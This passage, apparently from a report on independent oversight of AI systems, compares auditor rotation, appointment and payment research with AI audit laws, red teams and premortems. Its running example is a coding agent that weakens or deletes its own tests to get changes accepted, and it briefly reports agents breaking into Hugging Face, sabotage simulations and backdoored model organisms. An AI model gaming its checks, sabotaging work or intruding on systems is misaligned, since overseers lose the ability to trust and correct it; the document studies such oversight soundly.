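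Product recalls are a better test, because they don't depend on what an inspector chose to write down. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, followed medical-device plants over seven years. In general, inspection results reliably predicted later recalls, but they became unreliable as an investigator gained experience of the same plant. The rate of recalls was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant and 57% higher after the third, both compared with the first visit, whatever the inspection found. In a hypothetical case where 10% of plants had a recall within some period after a first visit, about 12% would have one after a second visit and 15% after a third.

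These increases come from a post hoc analysis. A similar pattern could arise if managers tended to send the same investigator back to troubled plants. Still, the result fits the factory audits, and the decline already begins on the second visit. Ball and colleagues propose rotating investigators and planning the order in which they visit plants.

### Partners and firms in financial audits

In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company and the partner who reviews that work must both step down after five years in a row and stay away for another five. Until the early 2000s, lead partners could stay for seven years and return after two. Congress tightened the rules after the energy company Enron collapsed and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

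Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US audit firms. The data cover 3,333 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014 and include 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of them required by the five-year rule. Their measures of audit quality included signs of manipulated earnings, corrections to published accounts and faults that inspectors found in the audits.

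On average, audit quality did not decline the longer a partner served, and there was little evidence that a new partner brought a "fresh look", except that companies announced more corrections to earlier accounts in the two years after a change of partner. This may mean that new partners found errors their predecessors had missed. The published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, has the same main findings.

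This is weaker evidence against rotation than it looks, because every partner in the data worked under the five-year limit. The study cannot show what would happen if partners stayed for fifteen years. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a serious decline in audit quality. They also note that US auditors face strict inspections, lawsuits and close attention from investors, any of which might keep a long-serving partner careful.

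The audit firms paid for extra work after a change of partner, which may explain why the new partners' lack of knowledge did not appear to harm quality. Audit hours rose in the first year after the change, while fees fell. Over the rest of the term, hours declined and fees recovered. At large clients, combined partner hours rose in the outgoing partner's last year, which suggests that the successor was already "shadowing" her. The new partner's hours did not jump afterwards. A company that rotates its AI auditors without paying for extra hours would probably have a worse first year than these firms did.

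Other studies of partner rotation report conflicting effects. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) found lower reporting quality in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two, especially at larger clients. Gipper and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Lennox, Wu and Zhang that found an improvement after mandatory rotation, and another study that found no change. Many of the earlier studies used small samples or data from countries with different rules, so the larger US study deserves more weight for American audits. But it does not show what happens where regulators and investors watch auditors less closely.

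The European Union requires banks, insurers and listed companies to change their audit firm, generally after ten years, though member states can allow longer. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board raised the same idea in 2011 and later dropped it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had objected that changing firms would greatly increase costs and could make audits worse, and the House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid the board from requiring it.

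Some of the later findings support that objection. Gipper and colleagues found that audit hours rose and fees fell more sharply after the 431 changes of audit firm in their data than after an ordinary change of partner. PCAOB inspectors were also more likely to fault the new firm's first audit, which the researchers attribute partly to the firm's unfamiliarity with the client. However, new firms were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls, which could be a benefit of a fresh look. Companies seldom change audit firms without a reason, and the ones that switch may already be in trouble, so a mandatory change might have different effects.

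### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, stations resident inspectors at power plants, where they work beside the same managers and engineers every day. NRC (2005) limited each posting to seven years but let inspectors stay in the job as long as they performed acceptably, which fits the finding that general experience helps. The March 2025 version of these rules, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, omits the seven-year limit, though the agency may set one elsewhere. NRC (2026) still listed that version as current in August 2026.

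The 2025 rules also use milder remedies. A resident inspector must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. Her manager should watch her at work at least once a year where practicable, and must record in her annual review whether she is objective. Managers consider, for example, whether she checks the plant's information for herself and whether the facts support her findings. If a pattern suggests that she has lost her objectivity, the regional managers should act immediately rather than wait for her posting to end.

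The agency defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards a plant. An auditor who has quarrelled with a company for years may reject its sound explanations, and rotation could help with this as much as with friendship. A week elsewhere also takes few resources. An auditor of the coding agent who spent a week on another company's agent might notice that the other company doesn't let its agent edit its own tests.

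### Laux's principle of periodical mandates

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) takes six principles from democratic theory and applies them to AI oversight, including rotation. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that people can trust a democracy because its institutions are built on distrust. For instance, officials serve limited terms, and courts can overrule them. Laux wants similar safeguards against overseers who lack competence or have the wrong incentives. His principles are mainly for public institutions, but he thinks they can also help companies.

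- Justification: an institution shows that its overseers are competent, ideally by testing them.
- Periodical mandates: auditors serve for limited periods.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, so that one person's bias or bad motive does less harm.
- Limited competence of institutions: oversight bodies with similar technical skill check one another, and none of them gathers too much power.
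- Justiciability and accountability: people can complain or appeal when oversight fails, and overseers may be liable for negligence.
- Transparency: the public can find out whether a person is really involved and how well overseers perform.

These principles can conflict. Laux acknowledges that periodical mandates may leave auditors too little time to develop the skill that justification requires. He suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence, but does not propose a length of term. In collective decisions, members of a group can reinforce one another's errors. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match. If this is meant to improve accuracy by pooling their judgements, Laux thinks the Act should require a third person, because two are almost always too few.

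Laux applies periodical mandates only to people who check a system from outside the decision, such as auditors, and not to those who help make the decision, such as radiologists or code reviewers. He is mainly concerned with auditors' incentives rather than dulled attention. If developers can choose their auditors, an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to please them, and a fixed term removes the prospect of renewal. This works less well if a few large developers dominate the market, because an auditor who must leave one will soon need work from another, which may have heard how strict she is. Rotation can therefore only supplement rules on who appoints and pays auditors.

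Laux's argument is theoretical, and he does not test whether rotation improves AI audits. He wrote while the AI Act was still a draft. The final Act does not require rotation, and no other AI law or technical standard appears to. The closest EU rule is probably in the Digital Services Act, which bars a firm from auditing the same very large online platform under that law for more than ten years in a row. Those audits can cover the algorithms that recommend content, but the law is not specifically about AI.

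### How far the evidence applies to AI

An accountant's knowledge of a client stays useful for years because the business and its accounts usually change slowly. But a developer may replace the model behind a coding agent several times during one auditor's term. Much of what the auditor knows about the agent's typical faults then goes out of date, so the company loses less by replacing her. Keeping her also becomes riskier, because she may assume that the new model fails in the same ways as the old one. These are both reasons for shorter terms than in finance.

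Rotating auditors quickly may also have drawbacks. Financial auditors work to detailed common standards, so a new partner already knows roughly what a good audit looks like. AI auditing has fewer settled methods, so a newcomer may have to work out how to test the system as well as how it works. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. If only two people can audit a system competently, frequent rotation just alternates between them and brings in few new ideas.

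The reassuring result from US financial audits probably transfers least, because that profession has outside inspections and a serious risk of lawsuits. An AI auditor without those pressures might become lenient sooner than the partners in the study. The factory auditors and medical-device investigators may be closer to her situation because they make occasional visits to judge a complicated operation, and in both cases familiarity was associated with worse results.

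None of these studies covers people who accept or reject outputs all day. A code reviewer who moves to another system every year would see each one afresh, but rotation would not help if she misses faults because she has too many changes to read. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, who corrected many wrong risk scores, also relied on their experience of the job. Moving such overseers between similar systems is safer than giving them unfamiliar work.

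### Choosing the length of a term

The best length for an auditor's term depends on how fast her knowledge and familiarity grow. In an invented example, an auditor detects 50% of the coding agent's faults in her first year. Her detection rate rises to 60% and then 65% as she learns the system, then falls to 60%, 55% and 50% over the next three years as familiarity begins to outweigh knowledge. If every successor follows the same course, the average detection rate over a full term depends on the term's length. The table compares this example with a system that auditors learn slowly (30, 40, 50, 60, 60 and 55%) and one that they learn quickly (60, 62, 58, 52, 46 and 40%).

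| Length of term | Average detection, first example | Slow to learn | Quick to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 years | 55.0% | 35.0% | 61.0% |
| 3 years | 58.3% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 4 years | 58.8% | 45.0% | 58.0% |
| 5 years | 58.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% |
| 6 years | 56.7% | 49.2% | 53.0% |

In these examples, an auditor should stay as long as her next year is likely to be better than her average so far. In the first example, her fourth year (60%) is better than the average of her first three (58.3%), but her fifth (55%) is worse than the average of her first four (58.8%), so she should leave after four years. An auditor should stay all six years on the slow-to-learn system and leave the quick-to-learn system after two.

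A company won't know these percentages in advance, and they are hard to measure. Even if two auditors each searched for 100 seeded faults, the standard error of the difference between their detection rates would be about 7 percentage points, too large to distinguish 60% from 55%. But the exact length of the term may not matter much. In the first example, any term from three to five years gives nearly the same average, while changing auditors every year lowers the average by almost nine points compared with the best term. Three or four years is a reasonable starting point for a system that takes a year or two to learn, and the company can shorten the term if the system changes often.

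Rotation also helps because different people have different blind spots, a benefit the averages don't show. A successor, like a second reader, adds less the more she misses the same faults as her predecessor. She should therefore preferably have a different background and not work from the same checklist.

### Arranging the handover

Replacing the lead auditor costs less than replacing the firm, and her colleagues can pass on what they know. It removes the influence of her loyalties and past verdicts, but the firm still has a financial interest in keeping the client and may use the same methods. A company could change the lead auditor every three or four years and the firm less often, perhaps every eight to ten. If colleagues at the current firm could help a new lead auditor, the company should not change firms at the same time. If there is only one auditor, a week-long visit from an outsider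 each year provides some of the benefit at lower cost.

An overlap lets the newcomer learn before she takes over. If a full year of shadowing replaced the weak first year in the first example, the average over a four-year term would rise from 58.8% to 60%. The company would pay a second auditor for one year in every four to gain little more than one percentage point. An overlap of a few weeks would be more sensible for most systems. A long overlap can also defeat the purpose of rotation, because the newcomer may pick up her predecessor's assumptions as well as knowledge.

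Handover notes can also pass an auditor's bias on to her successor. On her first day, the new auditor needs facts, such as how the agent works, what permissions it has, what has changed since the last audit and which faults have been confirmed. Her predecessor's opinions of the system and its staff can wait. She should first list what she considers the main risks, then compare her list with her predecessor's. Anything that appears on only one list deserves a closer look.

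The company should also decide whether an auditor may return after a break. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that partners who returned after their compulsory break tended to treat former clients more favourably than other partners did. They were also more likely to return to clients whose accounts had needed larger corrections just before the break ended. A client that has had a strict auditor may therefore want the old one back, so someone other than the client's managers should approve any return.

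A fixed term should not protect a poor auditor until it ends. Gipper and colleagues found that unexplained early changes of audit partner tended to follow years with more corrections to accounts and more faults found by inspectors, which suggests that firms sometimes remove partners whose audits go wrong. But a developer could also remove an auditor early for finding too much. Early removal should therefore require written reasons and the approval of someone whose work the auditor does not audit.

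The newcomer should also review some of the concerns her predecessor closed or left closed, because she has no earlier decision of her own to defend. She could start with the concerns that would be most serious if true and add a random sample of the rest, reading the original evidence before the reasons for closing them. For the coding agent, she would reopen the concern about weakened tests, restore a few of the tests the agent deleted and run them herself.

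## Who chooses, pays and places the auditor

A newly rotated auditor has no past verdicts to defend, but the company may have picked her because she is known to be lenient. Choosing auditors this way can bias audits even if every auditor is honest. In an invented example, five firms could audit the coding agent and would report 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% of its faults. Their past reports show roughly how strict each one is. A company that wants a clean report hires the most lenient firm, switches to the second most lenient when a rotation rule forces it to, then later switches back. If the two firms serve equal terms, they report 45% of the faults on average, whereas firms drawn at random would report 60%.

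The company usually also pays the auditor, which gives her a reason to please it. It usually supplies most of her information too, so she may never see records that would change her mind.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures water and air pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

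Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. A random half, 233 plants, spent two years under new rules, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
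- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year only, the fee varied from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements.

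Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The usual fee did not cover the cost of taking all the measurements, so many auditors had probably skipped some.

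Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the colleges' measurements under the old rules. Under the new rules the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still placing 39% of the particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so the improvement did not come from attracting better firms. These auditors already knew how to measure pollution, so training them in measurement would not have addressed the problem.

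The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of punishing extreme violations far more severely than small ones. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit, so plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

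The size of this effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time if the people doing the repeat measurements began to collude with auditors.

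### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment can show that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. It provides no direct evidence that paying auditors from a central pool or assigning them at random would work by itself.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone repeats some of the readings. Auditors who are paid more but not checked can keep the money and still invent readings. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

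The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. No similar jump occurred under the old rules. But the researchers did not withhold the bonus from a random group, so something else may have changed at the same time. They also reassigned auditors at the start of each year, and a plant's new auditor may have reported more pollution than the previous one.

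The evidence on repeat measurements is weaker still. Under the old rules, auditors seemed to report more accurately when the colleges had recently checked one of their plants. Extra income alone is unlikely to explain the main result, because firms working under both sets of rules could have spent it on better audits everywhere.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

The Gujarat experiment suggests five questions about an audit of an AI company: who appoints the auditor, who pays her, what she can see, who publishes her findings and who checks her work. Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these audits from 2028 for companies that train very large models and, with their affiliates,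 have annual revenues above $500 million.

Each company must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's results. However, the audit provisions do not stop the company from choosing a more lenient auditor the following year.

The auditor checks whether the company has published a framework for managing catastrophic risks, followed it and met related duties. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that this tests companies against their own standards. A company with an undemanding framework could pass by following it faithfully. The Act limits this problem somewhat by prescribing topics the framework must cover and requiring the auditor to assess internal controls. Even this kind of audit was politically difficult. New York dropped a similar requirement from its own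 AI law after months of negotiations that, according to the Center, industry heavily influenced.

California has focused on who may call themselves an auditor. The enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page requires a state agency to set up, by 2028, a process for designating "independent verification organisations" and for suspending or removing them. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. The companies they assess may pay them market rates, but payment cannot depend on the result. Developers do not have to use one, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. Developers may still want an audit because a court can treat it as relevant but not conclusive evidence when somebody sues over harm from an AI system.

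A second California law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page, from 2029 only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls needed to comply with state law. They may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, or conduct an audit if a financial or other relationship would be likely to impair their independence. People can report misconduct to the state, which can investigate and remove an auditor from the register.

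| | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor? | The researchers, at random | The developer | The developer, if it wants an SB 813 assessment |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The developer | The assessed company may pay |
| What can she see? | The plant, on scheduled visits | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | SB 813 creates no right of access |
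| Who receives or publishes the findings? | The plant and the regulator receive them | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | SB 813 does not require publication of assessments |
| Who checks her work? | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings | The audit provisions require no repeat checks | The state can investigate and remove auditors |

Neither state has adopted random assignment, a central pool, routine repeat checks or pay for accuracy. California can remove auditors, but Gujarat's regulator had a similar power under the old rules, when false reports were common. A company that receives an overly favourable audit has no reason to complain, so the state will depend on competitors, whistleblowers or later incidents to reveal a problem. AB 1405 helps by barring registered auditors from retaliating against employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing.

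AI auditors may nevertheless have a stronger incentive to protect their reputations than Gujarat's auditors did, because a firm with a few prominent clients has more to lose from a public failure than one of many small firms inspecting textile plants. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated markets can strengthen this incentive, but think recent American experience shows that reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

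### Money, access and explanations

An auditor can depend on a company without receiving a fee. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for its models. METR also used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack.

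This does not show that METR's findings were biased. Reading the agents' records may take a great deal of computing, and METR might have read less without the credits. But OpenAI could decline to provide credits next time, and a related model, like any AI reader, might miss the same things as the models it was investigating. Money from an independent pool would have let METR choose its tools more freely. METR could also have had another developer's model reread a sample of the records.

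Illinois gives auditors broad access, including to unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. But the developer may require them to work on its premises and may forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions protect secrets, including information that could help someone steal a model. They also make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could preserve everything the auditor examined in a secure archive, which an independent checker could later open.

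The developer may also redact the published report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions where it safely can. It also sends the state a redacted copy. Secrecy can also affect government reviews, whose independence outsiders cannot judge without knowing the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026) urged President Trump to publish the voluntary framework for federal reviews of advanced AI systems.

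Even an auditor with full access can change her mind when the company explains away her findings. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an informal experiment in which AI models audited decisions by other AI models in 150 cases. The evidence was always slightly too weak to justify approval. When the audited model could respond to the auditor's first verdict, the auditor switched from suspicion to approval without new evidence in about 12% of cases. Telling the auditor to stay independent and judge only the evidence reduced this to 4%.

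When the audited model could not respond, none of 25 cases ended in wrongful approval. With so few cases, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing none even if the true rate were 12%. The test also included no cases in which approval was right, so it cannot show whether explanations sometimes correct an auditor's mistaken scepticism. A human auditor should hear the company's side, because there may be a good reason for an odd-looking permission.

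The experiment suggests a useful rule for people too. If an auditor objects that nobody has tested whether the coding agent can edit its own tests, she should withdraw the objection only when she sees a test or can explain in writing why none is needed. A promise to test it later is not enough. This rule can be too rigid when the company points out a better reading of evidence she already has. She should be able to accept that reading if she records what changed her mind.

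### Evaluators inside AI companies

An evaluator who works inside an AI company can see things that an annual visitor would miss. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to doing so unilaterally, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same.

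Daily access could have helped with several of the failures described earlier. An embedded evaluator might have read the test record in which one of Anthropic's models concluded that its target was real and stopped. If someone proposed removing a monitoring rule, she could ask about it then instead of discovering the change at the next audit. She would also have more chances to hear vague unease, like that of OpenAI's testers about GPT-4o, before it became part of a dispute over whether to launch.

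But she might also hope for a job at the company, and could grow used to the company much faster than the medical-device investigators grew used to the plants they visited. The resident inspectors at nuclear plants are a closer comparison, but they answer to a regulator. An evaluator would have much weaker protection if the AI company could remove her at will.

An embedded evaluator is therefore most useful for gathering evidence, with an auditor who does not know the staff making the final judgement. The evaluator could preserve records, follow up odd results and report directly to an outside body. Deliberately planted faults could show whether she is becoming less attentive. However, she might notice faults and excuse them, so her reports also need checking against the records.

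On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A board committee could choose the auditor, which would be an improvement at companies where managers now choose who examines their work. But NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that appointed a lenient auditor would face no legal penalty under it.

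### Taking the choice away from the company

An independent body could assign auditors, set their fees and pay them from a pool funded by AI developers. It could also send a second team to repeat a random fifth of each auditor's tests. If an auditor falsified one result, the chance of a repeat test exposing it would be at most 20%. If she falsified five, the chance that at least one would be repeated is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵, assuming each test is selected independently). Random repeats therefore deter habitual leniency better than they deter a single lie about a serious fault, so the body should always repeat the most important tests.

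Pollution is easier to remeasure than the safety of an AI system. A second team can rerun a test only if the developer has kept the same model version and settings, and even then the results may vary. Two honest auditors may also disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, since that is partly a matter of opinion. Paying auditors for every fault they report would reward false alarms, so a bonus should depend on how well they distinguish deliberately planted faults from sound cases.

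Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and 34 in its second, but there may be only a handful of firms able to audit the most advanced AI systems, some with ties to the developers. The assigning body would have to exclude firms with conflicts of interest before drawing from the rest. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in complex settings, which is consistent with the argument for terms of three or four years.

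*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) proposes dedicated bodies to oversee AI used in courts, because individual judges may lack full control over the systems that advise them. These bodies would help design the systems and have people review their use. They could notice patterns across many judges' cases, much as an analyst could have found the faulty risk scores that Allegheny County's hotline workers corrected one at a time. However, a body that helps design a system has an interest in defending it, so a separate team should review its use. The proposal is a legal argument, and who would appoint and fund the bodies still has to be settled.

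A company with one coding agent can copy much of this without waiting for a law. Someone outside the engineering department could draw the auditor by lot from a shortlist of qualified firms and agree a fixed fee and term. The fee should cover a proper audit. If that takes 300 hours at $150 an hour, it costs $45,000, and a fee of $25,000 would cover only about 167 hours (all figures invented). The auditor should choose which records to examine, send the report to the board and the engineers at the same time, and be free to tell the board if anyone restricts access. Another firm could then repeat a few of the tests without first seeing the results.

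## Red teams and appointed dissenters

Even an auditor the company did not choose may share its assumptions about what could go wrong. A red team, a group whose job is to find flaws, can challenge those assumptions.

Some red teams attack the AI system itself. UK AISI, for example, tested three Anthropic models in simulations where the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and could have sabotaged the development of later systems. A similar team might check whether a coding agent weakens tests to get its changes accepted.

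Other red teams challenge the overseers' conclusion that the system is safe. They might ask why the company believes its reviewers would notice a weakened test, and whether anyone has checked. A company needs this kind of challenge even if it already has people attacking the agent. Suppose those people find nothing in a month of attacks, and the manager concludes that the agent can safely work on the payment system. If they never tested it on payment code, the mistake is in her reasoning, and repeating the same attacks would not reveal it.

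### Role-played and sincere dissent

The easiest way to challenge a conclusion is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the decision the group favours, whatever her own view. The Catholic Church had one from 1587 to 1983 to argue against candidates for sainthood. But two experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues suggest that people think differently when they know the dissenter is playing a role.

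Nemeth describes both experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants in groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case, but the researchers had scripted the messages each participant received. All the participants favoured less than $150,000. Some then read arguments for a high award from someone who seemed to believe them, others read the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate, and the rest met no dissent.

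Participants who faced sincere dissent had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their original view than those who faced a sincere dissenter. If overseers react the same way, a devil's advocate could make them more certain that a faulty system is safe.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate would help a group more if its members knew what she really thought. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed solutions. Members either didn't know the advocate's own opinion, knew that she disagreed with her arguments, or knew that she agreed with them. The advocate did not significantly improve the number or quality of solutions in any of these versions, even when she was known to believe the arguments the experimenter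 had asked her to make. A sincere dissenter with the same script did. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is acting because they cannot persuade her.

These experiments measured thoughts and solutions, and more solutions do not always lead to a better decision. The scripts also prevented the dissenters from looking for new evidence, which a good red team does.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested the effect on confirmation bias more directly, using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option at first, while in others one member disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from mainly seeking information that supported their favoured option. Confidence partly explained the effect, presumably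 because people who are less sure look harder for evidence on both sides.

Role-played dissent may still be useful when nobody disagrees. In Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, 25 groups worked on a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also argues for an alternative plan. But the study compared the two methods only with each other.

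A company would therefore do better to recruit people who already have doubts. It could privately ask a dozen engineers and reviewers how likely the argument for the agent's safety is to contain a serious error. If most say 5% and two say 30%, those two are the obvious candidates. If everyone says 5%, the company could recruit from outside. It should ask the team to find out whether the argument is sound, rather than to argue against it, so that members can report what they believe. Some doubters object to everything, so the company also needs to check how often the team rejects sound arguments.

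### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. Collins's *The premortem* outlines the version that Gary Klein popularised. The leader describes the plan and says that it failed spectacularly. Each team member writes down possible reasons, then they take turns reading out one at a time, starting with the project manager. The manager uses the full list to strengthen the plan.

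Before letting the coding agent work on payments, the company could tell its reviewers to imagine that, a year later, the agent has caused a serious loss and their safety review missed the cause. Everyone then looks for flaws, so nobody has to be the only critic.

As Collins points out, a 1989 study found that people listed about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had already happened, but the study did not assess the quality of those reasons. A popular claim about the method, which Klein made in 2007, misstates this result as people becoming 30% better at correctly identifying reasons.

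Premortems make people less confident. Collins describes an experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. That rise is reasonable if the solutions are good, but people may also feel they have dealt with a risk just because they wrote something about it.

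*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also found a fall in confidence when 53 students assessed a cybersecurity plan. Students who did a premortem, in which they imagined that the plan had failed, lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and doing it in a group. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference, but an overseer who works alone could reasonably try the method.

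Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. A more useful experiment, by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), measured how well people found risks. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to identify risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo and suggest changes. Teams that used a premortem found more risks than teams that brainstormed, counting only those that expert judges considered both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the serious risks that people had missed in the real project on which the exercise was based. The judges did not know which method each team had used.

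*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which a total of 2,345 people predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced participants' confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but it had the side effect of making them more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather. Those who imagined failure did no more than the others to improve their results. Participants were judging their own performance, mostly in low-stakes tasks, so a team examining a colleague's plan may behave differently. The company could still ask each reviewer to name at least one cause of failure that it controls, and put someone in charge of checking each serious cause.

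Premortems also have political risks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that when a government team holds one, the results might leak and reduce support for a strategy, or participants might use the exercise to water the strategy down or delay it. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. This secrecy may help people speak freely, but without a record nobody can later check whether the manager acted on what they said. A company could compromise by recording each risk and the manager's answer, but not who raised the risk.

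### Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team

Anthropic has a permanent internal red team that reviews its safety work. In the October talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger (2024) calls the team he leads a "second line of defense". The first line is the people who test the company's models and build safeguards. His team reads their reports and looks for flaws. At the time, Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks required the company to seek this kind of internal feedback before its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made final decisions on releasing and scaling up models.

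The team also builds what it calls model organisms, which are AI models deliberately made to misbehave. It studies them much as biologists study diseases in mice. These models can also be used to test safety arguments, since any argument that implies such a model is safe must be faulty.

One team built models that wrote vulnerable code under certain conditions, and found that ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Such training is therefore not enough evidence that a model is safe. The result does not show how often models develop such behaviour on their own.

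The team's findings go to the people who make the decision, which is a strength. But its members work for the company whose conclusions they review, and a requirement to seek feedback is weaker than a requirement to respond to it.

### Outside reviews of risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work or safeguards, along with two reviews of the report. The report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), describes itself as practice for the safety arguments that the company's policy would require for more capable models. It concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing significantly to a later catastrophe through such sabotage was very low but not negligible.

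The alignment stress-testing team wrote one review, and the non-profit METR wrote the other. A talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, says that the internal team had access to all the information that the people who wrote the report had, and that METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic. METR received the unredacted report, other internal material and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025).

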